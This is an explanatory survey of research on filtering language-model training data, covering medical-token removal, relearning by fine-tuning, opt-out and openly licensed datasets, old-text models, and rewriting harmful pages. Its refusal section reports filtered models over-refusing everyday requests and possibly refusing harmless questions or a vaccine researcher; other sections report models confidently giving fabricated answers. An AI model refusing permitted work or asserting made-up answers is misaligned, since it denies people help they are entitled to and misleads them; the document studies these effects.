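Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. Models this small have too little dangerous ability to measure, so the researchers used medicine to represent hazardous knowledge and biology to represent a closely related subject, as in Glarou and Jaggi's experiments. Their definition of medicine covered symptoms, treatments, human physiology and the study of viruses. It left out psychiatry, public health and pregnancy, so the filtered models were presumably still trained on a fair amount of text about illness.

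They compared document filtering with two ways of filtering tokens. In loss masking, the method that Wang and colleagues used on toxic Reddit posts, the training software leaves the medical tokens out of the loss:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for a medical token and 1 for any other. Token removal uses the same loss but also replaces each medical token in the text with a marker that hides it. Take the sentence "The nurse inserted the catheter and went home." With loss masking, the model reads about the catheter but learns to predict only the other words. With token removal, it never sees the catheter at all.

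To find the medical tokens, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. They picked out 600 medical features in Google's Gemma 2 model. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features, or if it activated one and stood next to a token they had already labelled. The second rule catches whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", as well as single technical terms. Labelling all the training data this way would have taken too much computation, so they trained a much smaller classifier on the labels they had. It had an F1 score of 0.89 on web pages.

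Document filtering is much less precise than token filtering. The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but about half the tokens in those documents were not medical. Only about 23% of all documents contained no medical tokens, so many of the documents it kept had some. Rathi and Radford trained 521-million-parameter models with between 3% and 50% of the tokens filtered out. For the same drop in medical performance, token filtering reduced biology performance less than document filtering did.

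### How much medicine the models lost

For each filtered model, Rathi and Radford measured the loss on medical papers and estimated how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict those papers equally well:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{computation used by the filtered model}}{\text{computation an unfiltered model needs for the same loss}}$$

For the largest model, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document filtering and over 7,000-fold with token removal. Both kinds of filter had a bigger effect on larger models. The 7,000 figure is probably rough, because it seems to depend on extending a trend line. The models span a factor of roughly 100 in computation, so an unfiltered model with 7,000 times less computation than the largest would be smaller than any in the study.

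The difference between token filtering and document filtering looks smaller on exams. All the filtered models scored near chance on questions from Indian medical entrance exams and the US medical licensing exam, although token filtering lowered scores on the US questions more than document filtering did. Token filtering also slightly lowered biology scores, while scores in other sciences and the humanities stayed about the same.

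The researchers then trained the largest models to chat, asked them common health questions and used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge the answers. According to the paper's text, token filtering made answers 4 times less coherent and relevant than the unfiltered model's and 10 times less correct. A chart caption instead gives 3 times less coherent and relevant and up to 20 times less correct. Correctness fell most in both sets of figures. The judge counted a reply as correct if it was true, even if it didn't answer the question, so the filtered models often failed to produce any true statement. Document filtering had a milder effect.

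Filtering was about ten times less effective when Rathi and Radford began it only after 40% of training. Mistakes in the labels also weakened the filter considerably, but a developer can compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold to remove more text. This worked better in larger models, which could learn biology from the remaining text, but it made models of every size somewhat worse at other subjects.

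### Why the gap grows and then closes quickly

Rathi and Radford found that larger models lost more from filtering but also needed a smaller share of their original training to relearn medicine. These results seem to conflict. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (Marosi and Antal, 2026) explains both with experiments on chess, molecules, computer code and web text.

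The chess experiments used loss masking to withhold one skill, responding when the king is in check, and compared models that were equally good at predicting everything else. When both models were still fairly weak, the masked model's odds of choosing a legal reply over one that left the king in danger were an estimated 13% or so of the normally trained model's odds. When both were strong, the estimate was about 1.4%. Models learn something about check from other positions, but far less than from direct practice, so the normally trained model pulled further ahead.

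However, the model trained without these examples was still learning how pieces move and which moves are good, and it could use that knowledge once the missing examples were added back. It needed fewer examples the more it had learned in general. Larger models show both trends more strongly because they learn more during training.

Marosi and Antal also trained a 7-billion-parameter model with only 3% of the usual documents about Rust, a programming language. Of the Rust programs it wrote, 18% compiled, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model. They then continued training it on unfiltered data. After extra training equal to 13% of the original amount, 37% of its programs compiled, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model.

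This is a reason for caution about the durability that O'Brien and colleagues found. They retrained their models on 300 million tokens, only 0.055% of the number used in the original training, so an attacker with more text might get much further. Durability also depended on the kind of filter in Rathi and Radford's experiment, which compared filtering with RMU, a method that scrambles a finished model's internal activity on unwanted text. Relearning medicine took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

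### Fluent wrong answers

Rathi and Radford published their models' replies to five randomly chosen health questions. None of the 15 replies from filtered models contains an admission of ignorance. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the model trained with loss masking replied that "bullying, peer pressure, and social media can all contribute". The unfiltered model correctly gave contaminated food as the cause.

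The replies about telling a cold from Covid suggest how such errors arise. All three filtered models answered as if "cold" meant low temperature. The document-filtered one wrote that a cold occurs below 40°F and Covid below 70°F. These models had been trained on plenty of text about the weather, so they used the meaning they had learned. Some other replies just repeated the same few words, which a user would at least notice.

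Chess shows the same pattern more clearly, because a program can verify whether every move is legal. When the king was in check, Marosi and Antal's untrained model put 48% of its probability on moves that were illegal only because of the check, compared with 2% for the normally trained model. Yet it predicted which legal reply the human player would choose nearly as well as the normally trained model did. When there were several legal replies, the one it rated most likely matched the player's move 64% of the time, compared with 68% for the normally trained model and 30% by chance.

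The result was more extreme in the molecule experiment, where a model that had never trained on the symbol for closing a ring of atoms gave the correct symbol a probability of 0.0004 and added another atom instead. Neither of these models was trained to express doubt, and Rathi and Radford don't mention any such training for theirs. A commercial assistant with that training might do better.

Much larger assistants also make things up when answering specialised questions. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models on law, medicine, research papers and programming, which were chosen because they are full of details that rarely appear in training data. Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best, but about 30% of its checkable claims were unsupported, compared with about 60% without search. Nobody outside the companies can check what these models were trained on, so missing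 data is only one possible cause.

### Recognising and refusing the removed subject

A developer may accept a filtered model that is ignorant about weapons, as long as it recognises questions about them and refuses to answer. The toxicity experiments give reason to doubt that it would, since models trained on less abuse were worse at identifying abuse. Rathi and Radford also expected filtered models to have this problem, but their results surprised them.

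Linear probes fitted to separate medical tokens from other tokens worked almost as well on filtered models as on unfiltered ones, and the small gap closed as the models grew.

The largest chat models were then trained to refuse health questions and to answer everyday requests from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. On new questions, the model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing notably more everyday requests. The model trained with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one. The document-filtered model refused everyday requests almost as often as medical ones.

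The differences between these models might shrink with more refusal training. One model refused twice as often as the unfiltered model, so the unfiltered model can't have refused more than half the medical questions, even after training meant to make it refuse all of them. That training was therefore quite weak, and a commercial developer would do much more of it. The document-filtered model's over-refusal also depended on how the researchers set up the training. When they taught the models to produce a single refusal symbol instead of a sentence, the document-filtered model refused far fewer everyday requests and did only slightly worse than the unfiltered model on medical ones.

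Rathi and Radford's explanation is that a removed subject is easier to recognise than abuse. A model trained without medicine only has to separate words it has trained on from words it hasn't. Abuse mostly uses words that also appear in harmless text, so a model has to judge how a writer is using them. If this is right, the failure on toxicity doesn't conflict with the success on medicine.

If the explanation is right, a filtered model should also struggle to tell one removed topic from another, because the vocabulary of both is unfamiliar. The researchers tested this by fitting probes to separate neurology papers from infectious disease papers. Compared with the unfiltered model, the probes did substantially worse on token-filtered models, as predicted, but about as well on document-filtered ones. The test used only the smallest models, with 61 million parameters. Small token-filtered models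 had also done worst at separating medicine from everything else, so this weakness might fade in larger models too.

The refusal results only partly fit the explanation. Token removal hid the medical words completely and led to the most refusals, while loss masking left them visible and gave no benefit. Document filtering left some medical words scattered through the remaining pages, so the model was partly familiar with them, which may be why it refused so many requests it should have answered. But the unfiltered model had seen all of those words many times and still separated the two kinds of request better than the document-filtered model did.

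If token-removal models refuse whatever is unfamiliar, they might also refuse harmless questions about an obscure hobby or a small country. Rathi and Radford tested harmless requests only with Alpaca's everyday instructions, which wouldn't reveal this. They accept that filtering gives a developer little control within the removed subject. A developer who removed all of medicine would struggle to teach the model to discuss strokes but refuse questions about infections. If dangerous biology were removed, a vaccine researcher would probably get the same refusal as someone planning an attack.

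### Whether confidence falls along with knowledge

A model that gave its wrong medical answers low probability would be much safer than one that gave them high probability, because software could detect the low confidence and warn the user or run a search. Suppose a filtered model gets 25% of four-option questions right. If it gives every option a probability of 25%, its calibration error is zero. If it always gives its chosen option 90%, the error is |0.25 − 0.90| = 0.65. Rathi and Radford's paper reports only accuracy on the medical exams, so their models' calibration error could be at either extreme.

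No one appears to have published a calibration test of a model trained without a whole subject. Running one would take little effort, since the probabilities that O'Brien and colleagues used to score their models would also show how confident those models were.

In the closest large study, *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) hid names instead of a subject. Before training, they replaced the names of people, places, organisations and other entities with numbered placeholders, so a sentence about Barack Obama's birthplace became one about a numbered person born in a numbered place. They trained models of 135 million to 3 billion parameters on this text and compared each with an ordinary model trained on the original. With no source to consult, one of the 1.7-billion-parameter models correctly answered 3.9% of questions on a test of general facts, compared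 with 34.7% for its ordinary counterpart.

When the prompt included a passage with the relevant information, the models trained without names were better calibrated. Their calibration error was 0.091 after training on 2.5 billion tokens and 0.076 after 20 billion, compared with 0.128 and 0.104 for ordinary models. Merely corrupting the data helped less. In models trained on 10 billion tokens, hiding names cut the error from 0.115 to 0.083, while masking random tokens or swapping names around left it at 0.104 or higher.

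Cohen and colleagues also tested whether the models would decline to answer when a search returned poor evidence. In a separate test, each model could choose whether to search. The table compares 1.7-billion-parameter models on a fact-checking test (FEVER) and two sets of general questions.

| Test | Declined, ordinary | Declined, names hidden | Searched, ordinary | Searched, names hidden | Unsupported answers, ordinary | Unsupported answers, names hidden |
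|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 13% | 20% | 34% | 47% | 14.9% | 8.6% |
| Natural Questions | 11% | 19% | 41% | 56% | 21.5% | 13.2% |
| TriviaQA | 10% | 17% | 38% | 49% | 18.7% | 11.4% |

The models trained without names declined more often but also scored higher, so they weren't just avoiding hard questions. On Natural Questions, training without names raised the score with search results from 35.7 to 44.9. Cohen and colleagues then trained both kinds of model to say they didn't know the answer to questions they had previously got wrong. The average F1 score was about six points higher for the models trained without names, although the paper gives different scores in its text (29.0 against 23.2) and its table (34.1 against 28.0).

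These results may not carry over to a model trained without a subject. Cohen and colleagues measured calibration with the evidence in the prompt, so a good model only had to judge whether a passage answered the question. A user asking a filtered model about botulism may supply no passage. Hiding names also makes a model uniformly ignorant. In the main tests, software also replaced the names in each question with placeholders, so the model could learn that it always needs evidence when it sees one. A filtered model, by contrast, knows some subjects well and others hardly at all, and the question gives no sign of which kind it concerns, except perhaps the unfamiliar words that Rathi and Radford describe.

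Filtering training data for quality can also change a model's confidence, though the evidence is thin. In *The Magic Correlations*, Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on ordinary web pages with models trained on pages selected by a filter for educational value. They measured whether each model was more confident on the tests where it scored higher. On tests of whether one sentence follows from another, the filter lowered this correlation from 0.68 to −0.12 in models with 240 million parameters, but raised it by 0.16 in models with a billion.

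That category contains only four tests, so one odd score could change the correlation a lot. The measure also doesn't detect consistent overconfidence, since a model that overstated its accuracy by 30 points on every test would get a perfect correlation. The team's comparison of base and fine-tuned models may be more useful for planning a proper calibration test. At 240 million parameters, a base model's confidence predicted its confidence after fine-tuning fairly well, with an average correlation of about 0.7. At a billion parameters, the correlation was only about 0.4, so researchers would need to test the fine-tuned model as well as the base model.

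## Models trained only on permitted or out-of-copyright text

Unlike filters for toxic or hazardous text, which remove documents based on their content, exclusion for consent or copyright is based on who owns the text. It therefore removes some of the writing on almost every subject, but a model may lose nothing if the remaining text contains the same information.

### What opt-outs cost

Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, measured the loss as a "data compliance gap". This is the difference in test scores between two models that are identical except that one trained on everything and the other only on text from sites that haven't opted out:

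$$\text{gap} = \text{score}_{\text{all data}} - \text{score}_{\text{compliant data}}$$

A positive gap means that honouring opt-outs made the model worse. The gap varies with the test, the size of the model and the amount of training.

Fan and colleagues started with FineWeb-Edu, a set of web pages that a classifier had picked for their educational value. They checked which sites' robots.txt files barred AI crawlers in January 2025, and dropped those sites' pages even if the crawl had copied them years earlier. This removed 8% of the tokens. The sites that lost the most pages were mainly about news, science and technology, or health, and the share of personal blogs in the data rose. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens from the original data and another on 100 billion from the filtered data.

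Across ten general tests, the model trained on everything averaged 42.5% and the compliant one 42.8%. The compliant model's lead comes from one test with two answer options, on which it scored 57.5%, while the other model scored 52.2%, barely better than guessing. On the remaining nine tests, the model trained on everything led by 41.4% to 41.1%. Neither difference means much. Both models scored 32.0% on MMLU, only seven points above guessing, so they may have learned too little for the tests to show what knowledge the opt-outs had removed.

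The researchers next excluded 1,158 news publishers from the compliant data, removing another 4% of the tokens. The average score was 42.6%, and scores didn't fall even on questions about political claims and changing facts, where news should matter most. Fan and colleagues think other sites had supplied the missing content. They searched for documents sharing a run of 50 tokens with a *New York Times* article and found that honouring opt-outs had only reduced these from 0.354% of the data to 0.267%, because blogs and other sites had quoted or republished the newspaper.

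FineWeb-Edu may understate the value of news because its classifier selected educational pages. The compliant model also did worse on factual questions drawn from tables and lists, and on ones that used claims someone had altered to mislead advanced models.

### Medical publishers

In a version of the experiment that needed less compute, Fan and colleagues took a model trained only on compliant text and added some opted-out sites back for the last stage of training. They did this separately for large publishers of news, medicine, and maths and science. The table shows the results after a total of 1.7 trillion training tokens.

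| Text in the last stage | News questions (Reuters) | Medical research (PubMedQA) | Public health and science claims | School and college science (SciQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant only | 65.1% | 61.4% | 44.5% | 90.0% |
| With opted-out news | 64.6% | 61.2% | 44.7% | 90.2% |
| With opted-out medicine | 65.1% | 63.0% | 46.9% | 90.0% |
| With opted-out maths and science | 65.3% | 61.6% | 45.6% | 90.0% |

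Only the medical sites clearly improved scores on their own subject, by 1.6 points on one test and 2.4 on the other. In a shorter run of 100 billion tokens, they raised the score on public health and science claims by 0.6 points and did not raise the PubMedQA score. The team treats most of the other differences in the table as noise, and the 1.6-point gain isn't much larger than that noise.

The medical sites also supplied roughly 10 billion tokens of text, compared with 1 billion from the news sites. Medicine may depend more on a few large publishers, as Fan and colleagues suggest, or the team may have added more medical text. A fairer comparison would add the same number of tokens from each subject.

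Fan and colleagues also tested how much the models copy. Given the first 256 tokens of a *New York Times* article, the compliant model reproduced stretches of the original that were about 8% shorter than those reproduced by the model trained on all the data. On 1,000 factual questions drawn from the articles, the compliant model scored 27.5% and the other model 28.9%. They conclude that compliance makes a model lose some specific knowledge. That is plausible, but the two models differed by only 14 questions on a test where guessing scores 25%. A compliant model trained for much longer scored 30.2%, and putting news sites back into the last stage of its training didn't raise the score (30.1%).

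Fan and colleagues recommend that developers respect opt-outs, since models currently lose so little as a result. They warn that larger models might lose more, because they memorise more of their training data. The loss could also grow as more sites opt out, since the result depends on other sites still carrying the same facts.

### Copyrighted books and newspapers in Norwegian

Losing 8% of English web pages hardly matters because there are so many. Norwegian has far fewer, and much of its best writing was never freely available online. Norway's government wanted evidence for a scheme to pay authors, so it asked the National Library to find out what authors' work adds to a language model. De la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues (2024) trained 17 models of 7 billion parameters each for this project, which they describe in *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models*. The rights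 holders agreed to let their work be used in the experiment, and the team promised not to release any model trained on it.

The base dataset held 40 billion words of web pages, government reports, code and out-of-copyright books and newspapers, mostly in Norwegian. The extended dataset added copyrighted books and newspapers, including paywalled articles, for a total of 82 billion words. The team trained one model from scratch on each dataset, and a second pair starting from Mistral 7B, an existing model. The second pair is a weaker test because Mistral 7B's original training data may already have included copyrighted books.

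To separate the effects of different kinds of writing, the team further trained nine copies of the model that had been trained from scratch on the base dataset, each on a different selection from the copyrighted material. They tested the models on 28 Norwegian tasks, including reading comprehension, world knowledge, translation, summarising and social bias. Adding both books and newspapers tended to improve the results, while adding fiction seemed to make them worse.

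The two datasets differ in more than copyrighted text, so comparing them doesn't isolate its effect. The extended dataset had 42 billion more words, but only about 26 billion of them came from copyrighted books and newspapers. Much of the rest seems to be foreign-language text, which the team added to keep the balance of languages the same. Every model also trained for the same number of steps, which meant about three passes through the data for the base models and about two for the extended models. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from having more varied text, regardless of its copyright status.

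The result for fiction has a similar problem. The fiction subset had 5.3 billion words and the nonfiction subset 12.4 billion, yet the models trained on each for 10,000 steps. If those steps were as large as the earlier ones, training went through the fiction three or four times and the nonfiction about one and a half times. The tests were also unlikely to show a benefit from fiction, because they measured how varied and readable a model's writing was but not whether it could write a good story. A novelist could reasonably object to a payment scheme based on these scores.

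Training on newspapers improved Norwegian models but made no visible difference to English ones, probably because more copies of the same facts remain in English when newspapers are left out. When the *New York Times* opts out, hundreds of English-language sites still repeat its reporting. If a small country's newspapers and publishers all refuse, there may be very little else from which a model could learn about the same events.

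### Apertus

A Swiss public project has built large models while honouring opt-outs from training. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) describes models of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages. About 40% of the data isn't English. Several researchers from the compliance-gap study also worked on Apertus and used the same approach to consent.

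Apertus's developers took the one million English and one million non-English domains that contributed the most text and downloaded their robots.txt files in January 2025. If a site barred AI crawlers, they deleted its blocked pages from every crawl between 2013 and 2024. This removed about 8% of the English data and 4% of the rest. If they couldn't find a robots.txt file, they treated the site as usable. Much of the training text is therefore copyrighted material whose owners have not opted out.

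To protect privacy, they replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, except in maths and code, where the search produced too many false alarms. To reduce toxicity, they trained classifiers in nine languages and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each, however much abuse that language's web pages contained. In English, this probably removed a lot of harmless text, since Welbl and colleagues, using a different scorer, rated far less than 5% of C4 as toxic. Most of the other 1,800 or so languages had no toxicity filter.

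Apertus's developers also tried to prevent copying by changing how the model was trained. They used a method called the Goldfish objective, which leaves about 2% of the tokens out of the loss, much as Rathi and Radford left out medical words, so the model tends to make mistakes when reproducing a passage. To test this, the developers planted passages from out-of-copyright books in the training data, repeating some of them up to 128 times. They report that the method prevented word-for-word recall even of the repeated passages. A developer who is mainly worried about reproducing protected text may therefore not need to remove it, but this doesn't help an owner who objects to any use.

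Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested the Apertus models on knowledge, culture and following instructions in 94 languages. They describe Apertus as the strongest fully open model for its size on multilingual tests, and say it beats some models whose developers keep their data secret. This shows that a developer can honour opt-outs and still build a competitive model of 70 billion parameters. We can't tell how much the opt-outs weakened the model, because nobody trained a second Apertus on the unfiltered data. Training on a wide range of languages could have raised its multilingual scores by more than all the exclusions lowered them.

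### Models built from openly licensed text

A stricter approach uses only text whose owners have given everyone permission to reuse it, or whose copyright has expired. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025), in *The Common Pile v0.1*, collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources. They rejected licences that forbid commercial use or changes to the text. They also avoided sources they suspected of "licence laundering", which means reposting copyrighted work under a licence the poster had no right to grant. For ordinary web pages, they looked for Creative Commons notices, then checked the 1,000 largest sites by hand because a notice may cover only one photograph on a page.

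The resulting mix of text is unusual. The Common Pile has a great deal of computer code, scientific papers, court decisions, government documents and patents, along with old books, Wikipedia, technical forums and transcripts of over a million YouTube videos. Personal blogs, tutorials and writing about hobbies and sport are scarce, since few people who write these things think to attach a licence. In FineWeb-Edu, by contrast, honouring opt-outs raised the share of blogs. Most bloggers neither grant nor refuse permission, so everyday writing makes up a smaller share of the training data when permission is required and a larger share when only refusals are honoured.

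Kandpal and colleagues compared several datasets by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens from each. The model trained on a filtered version of the Common Pile beat models trained on three other openly licensed collections on every test. It also beat all the models trained on unlicensed text on MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions. But it did much worse than those models on three tests of common sense, including HellaSwag and PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks.

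The team suspects the cause is a shortage of everyday writing, citing research that links HellaSwag scores to blogs, tutorials, and writing about hobbies and sport. They didn't test this by adding such text. The experiment would be easy, and developers could use the results to decide which missing texts are worth paying for.

The same pattern appeared in a larger model, Comma v0.1-1T, which has 7 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens from the Common Pile. It beat models of similar size and training length on more than half the tests, with its biggest lead in programming, but fell behind on HellaSwag and PIQA. A version trained on two trillion tokens was roughly level with Llama 2 and similar models from 2023 and 2024, though reaching that length meant repeating some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, which was trained on 36 trillion tokens, did better on most tests. These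 results suggest that openly licensed text can match the same amount of unlicensed text fairly well, but there is much less of it.

*Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) contains about two trillion tokens, collected under similar rules in many more languages. Most of it is in the public domain. It includes old books and newspapers, financial reports, laws, scientific papers and code, with a small web section made up mainly of Wikipedia, YouTube transcripts and technical forums. It has little in common with the ordinary web. The team found that it included under 2% of the pages from the 1,000 largest sites in FineWeb, a popular web dataset.

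The 1.2-billion-parameter model built by Langlais and colleagues scored 0.797 on a multilingual grammar test, level with Google's Gemma 3 1B at 0.799. On two tests of common sense, it scored 0.526 and 0.541, only slightly above the 0.5 expected from guessing between two options, while Gemma scored about 0.59 on both. Langlais and colleagues call the results comparable with those of other small models. This is fair for grammar but less so for common sense, although Olmo, a model of similar size trained on ordinary web text, did no better on those tests.

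In Kandpal and colleagues' comparison, a model trained on Common Corpus did worse on every test than one trained on the Common Pile. All the tests were in English, and Common Corpus contains much less English, so the results are weak evidence of how well it works in French or German. The two teams also disagree about what counts as permitted. Langlais and colleagues relied on a catalogue called OpenAlex for the licences of scientific papers, while Kandpal and colleagues rejected it as unreliable.

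### The argument that copyright skews values

Legal caution may also affect a model's values, as Amanda Levendowski, an American legal scholar, argued in 2018 in *How Copyright Law Can Fix Artificial Intelligence's Implicit Bias Problem*. She reasoned that developers who fear a lawsuit turn to material that is easy to get and carries little legal risk, which she called "biased, low-friction data". One of her examples was the emails of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in a fraud scandal. Researchers used them widely because American regulators had published them, although Enron's staff were a poor model of ordinary conversation. She also discussed Wikipedia, whose editors are mostly men, and books old enough to be out of copyright, which reflect the prejudices of their time and contain little by people whom publishers then ignored. She proposed treating training on copyrighted work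 as fair use, so that developers could choose less biased sources.

Most large developers since then have trained on copyrighted web pages anyway and defended it in court. Her argument applies best to projects that accept the restriction, and their datasets partly support it. The Common Pile includes American books published before 1929, and the historical books and newspapers in Common Corpus are at least 80 years old. Langlais and colleagues say that many of these texts fall short of modern ethical standards and would lead a model to repeat harmful language, so they built a toxicity classifier to filter them. A developer that excludes modern books for legal reasons may therefore also have to exclude some old ones because they are offensive.

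But much of the modern permitted text has a different slant. Patents, software and scientific papers aren't bigoted, but they overrepresent the concerns of engineers and academics. Levendowski showed why a developer might end up with skewed sources. Whether a model picks up the values in those sources is a separate question, and the clearest evidence comes from models trained on no modern text.

### Models that have read only old text

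Several groups have trained models only on permitted or out-of-copyright text, mainly to study the past without hindsight. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model trained on 54 billion tokens of English published between 1700 and 1913. Books from Harvard's library supplied 97.7% of those tokens. Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford built talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on no text from after 1930. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), its 260 billion tokens came from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. Its makers avoided using modern AI tools to transcribe the scanned pages, because such tools can insert present-day facts into old text.

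Luo and colleagues compared these models with two modern ones. The last column of the table is for the instruction-trained models, and gives the share of historical events before each model's cutoff that it could date correctly and describe. The other scores are for base models.

| Model | Latest text | Parameters | School science (ARC-Easy) | HellaSwag | Events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
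| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% | 6.2% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% | 34.5% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% | Not tested |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% | Not tested |

The old-text models did poorly for their size, partly because of the tests. When the team rewrote suitable HellaSwag questions in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36.2% to 40.0% and Qwen3-4B's fell from 66.2% to 54.0%. A low score on a modern test can therefore reflect unfamiliar wording. This could also affect, to a lesser degree, a model trained on patents and asked about a beach holiday.

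How these models describe people is harder to establish, and the best evidence comes from models trained on Polish text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) trained models of 47 million to 349 million parameters on about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918, mostly from newspapers and magazines. These are base models, so they can't answer questions about their views.

Kocur gave the two larger models a phrase from the period, "The Jewish question in Galicia", and both continued it as a newspaper column. The 107-million-parameter model wrote about a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office, a stock figure of the hostile press. The largest model imitated a population study and invented its numbers. It put 700,000 foreign Jews in the province, but three lines away it counted 82,000 Jews in total. Kocur points out that a prompt phrased in the language of people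 hostile to Jews invites such answers. The test shows that the models can write antisemitic text, but not how often they would do so without such a prompt. When Kocur gave the largest model the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", it produced a birth notice.

To estimate how often prejudice appears unprompted, Kocur took openings from documents that named no national, ethnic or religious group and had the largest model continue them 2,577 times. The model mentioned such a group in 320 continuations, or 12.4%. Kocur read 32 of these, chosen at random, and judged three to be prejudiced. If that sample is typical, about 1.2% of all the continuations were prejudiced. With only three cases, though, the true rate could easily be a third of that or more than double. Kocur also asked five modern language models to judge an earlier version of the list. The highest rate of prejudice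 they reported was 6.3 times the lowest, so an automated count would have depended mainly on which model did the judging.

Most newspaper text is about prices, deaths and the weather, and the continuations, which a single reader judged, rarely mentioned a group at all. This may be why the rate seems low for a model trained on the press of the time. Without running the same test on a model trained on modern Polish, it isn't possible to tell from this figure how much of the prejudice comes from the age of the text.

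The Polish models also give fluent wrong answers about topics missing from their training text, as Rathi and Radford's models did about medicine. In two cases, the largest model replaced an unfamiliar event with the nearest one it had learned. Prompted about when the Berlin Wall fell, it gave 1896 and described a collapsing building that killed a crown prince. It dated Poland's entry into the European Union to 1669, treating the union as a royal one.

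### Why conversation makes old values harder to read

A model trained on old text has to be trained to converse before researchers can ask for its opinions, and most conversational training data is modern. Luo and colleagues object that talkie's makers used feedback from a modern AI system, which they say inevitably brings in modern language and behaviour. A tolerant answer from talkie about women's suffrage could therefore come from 1920s books or from the AI that graded its replies. Talkie's recall of past events also rose from 2.9% to 34.5% with this training. Most of that gain was probably information the model had already learned but couldn't give as an answer. Even so, the change is large enough to justify caution about treating talkie's replies as a record of the old text it was trained on.

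Luo and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by taking every example answer for TypewriterLM from text written before 1913. An answer could use only words from its source passage, plus a short list of common words such as "the". They still used modern AI to help write the questions and choose the best examples, so modern preferences may have influenced the selection. The team says modern social values could have leaked into the model undetected, because finding them would require drawing out the model's opinions and judging each one. They have published tests of the model's knowledge and of how it uses words whose meanings changed during industrialisation, but no comparable test of its moral views.

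Datasets of old text also usually contain some newer text. Libraries often date a journal by its first issue, so later volumes got into the 1913 data. Luo and colleagues traced one leaked answer, about the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to such a volume. Talkie could name the person who was American president in 1936. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026), a project to train a classical Chinese model on books written before 1840, first dated books by the dynasty named in their opening lines. The software misread the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, as the sixth-century Liang dynasty. Misdating all of an author's work might change a model's outlook, though a few modern pages in a huge collection would hardly affect it.

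A 1930 cutoff also does not give a model the outlook of the whole preceding century. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, found talkie only modestly good at matching the style of a given decade. It tended to sound more modern than typical nineteenth-century writing, probably because publishers produced more books towards the end of the period.

### Age, genre and licence

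A licence affects what a model learns only by determining which texts a developer can use. The mostly out-of-copyright texts used to train these models differ from Comma's and Apertus's in kind as well as age, so the models' faults are not a reliable warning about permitted data in general. For example, a Polish newspaper column from 1905 and an openly licensed paper on soil chemistry from 2020 have little in common except that both are free to reuse. If a model trained on such columns writes something antisemitic, the cause may be the period, the habits of newspapers or the choices of the libraries that scanned them. About four-fifths of Kocur's text came through a single institution.

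The Norwegian experiments come closest to separating these factors, because they tested different kinds of book within one language. But they didn't compare copyrighted and openly licensed writing of the same kind and date. Researchers could do this by training one model on openly licensed news sites and another on the same amount of news without open licences from the same years, then asking both the same questions about social groups. Age and genre would be roughly constant, so any difference would reflect which publishers choose open licences.

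The effect of the text's age would be just as easy to isolate, at least in small models. One model could be trained on Victorian debates in the British Parliament and another on recent ones. The records of these debates have kept much the same form for over a century, so the models would differ mainly in the age of their training text. The records are also free to reuse. TypewriterLM's data includes them up to 1913, and the Common Pile has House of Commons debates from 1918 onwards.

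## Comparisons of removal with rewriting, labelling and later training

Instead of deleting harmful text, developers can label it, outweigh it with better examples, have a language model rewrite it with an explanation of the harm, or leave it unchanged and rely on post-training. Two groups have trained otherwise similar models to compare removal with some of these options. Both found an alternative that worked better than removal, but their results differ on whether removal helped at all.

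### Rewriting and labelling harmful pages

For *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues scored educational web pages for harm, from 0 (safe) to 5. They trained a small classifier on GPT-4o-mini's scores for a sample of pages, ran it alongside a general language model, Qwen 2.5-7B, and kept the higher of the two scores. A page counted as fully safe only if both models gave it 0, which catches more harmful pages but also rejects more harmless ones. Automatic scorers can greatly overrate harm. A version of Llama that the team tried gave a 4 to an article about motorised sunglasses because of a supposed "suggestion of self-harm and potential radiation exposure".

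A Llama model rewrote the pages that scored 1 to 3, explaining why the material was sensitive. It used 12 formats, such as podcasts and classroom lectures, and produced over 100 billion tokens. One original page showed a postcard of a lynching in Duluth, Minnesota, in 1920. In the new version, a child asks about the picture and a parent talks about racism. The excerpt in the paper leaves out the town and the year, so rewriting can lose facts too.

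The team turned pages that scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker asks for something harmful and the other refuses and explains why. A model then rewrote these dialogues as short articles with a moral lesson, which the team calls moral education.

They also inserted a special tag at random positions in unsafe passages, adding up to 5% of each passage's length, so that the model would learn to predict the tag near harmful text. The software can then generate safer answers by keeping several possible continuations at once and, at each step, dropping the half that the model predicts are most likely to lead to the tag.

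### What each step contributed

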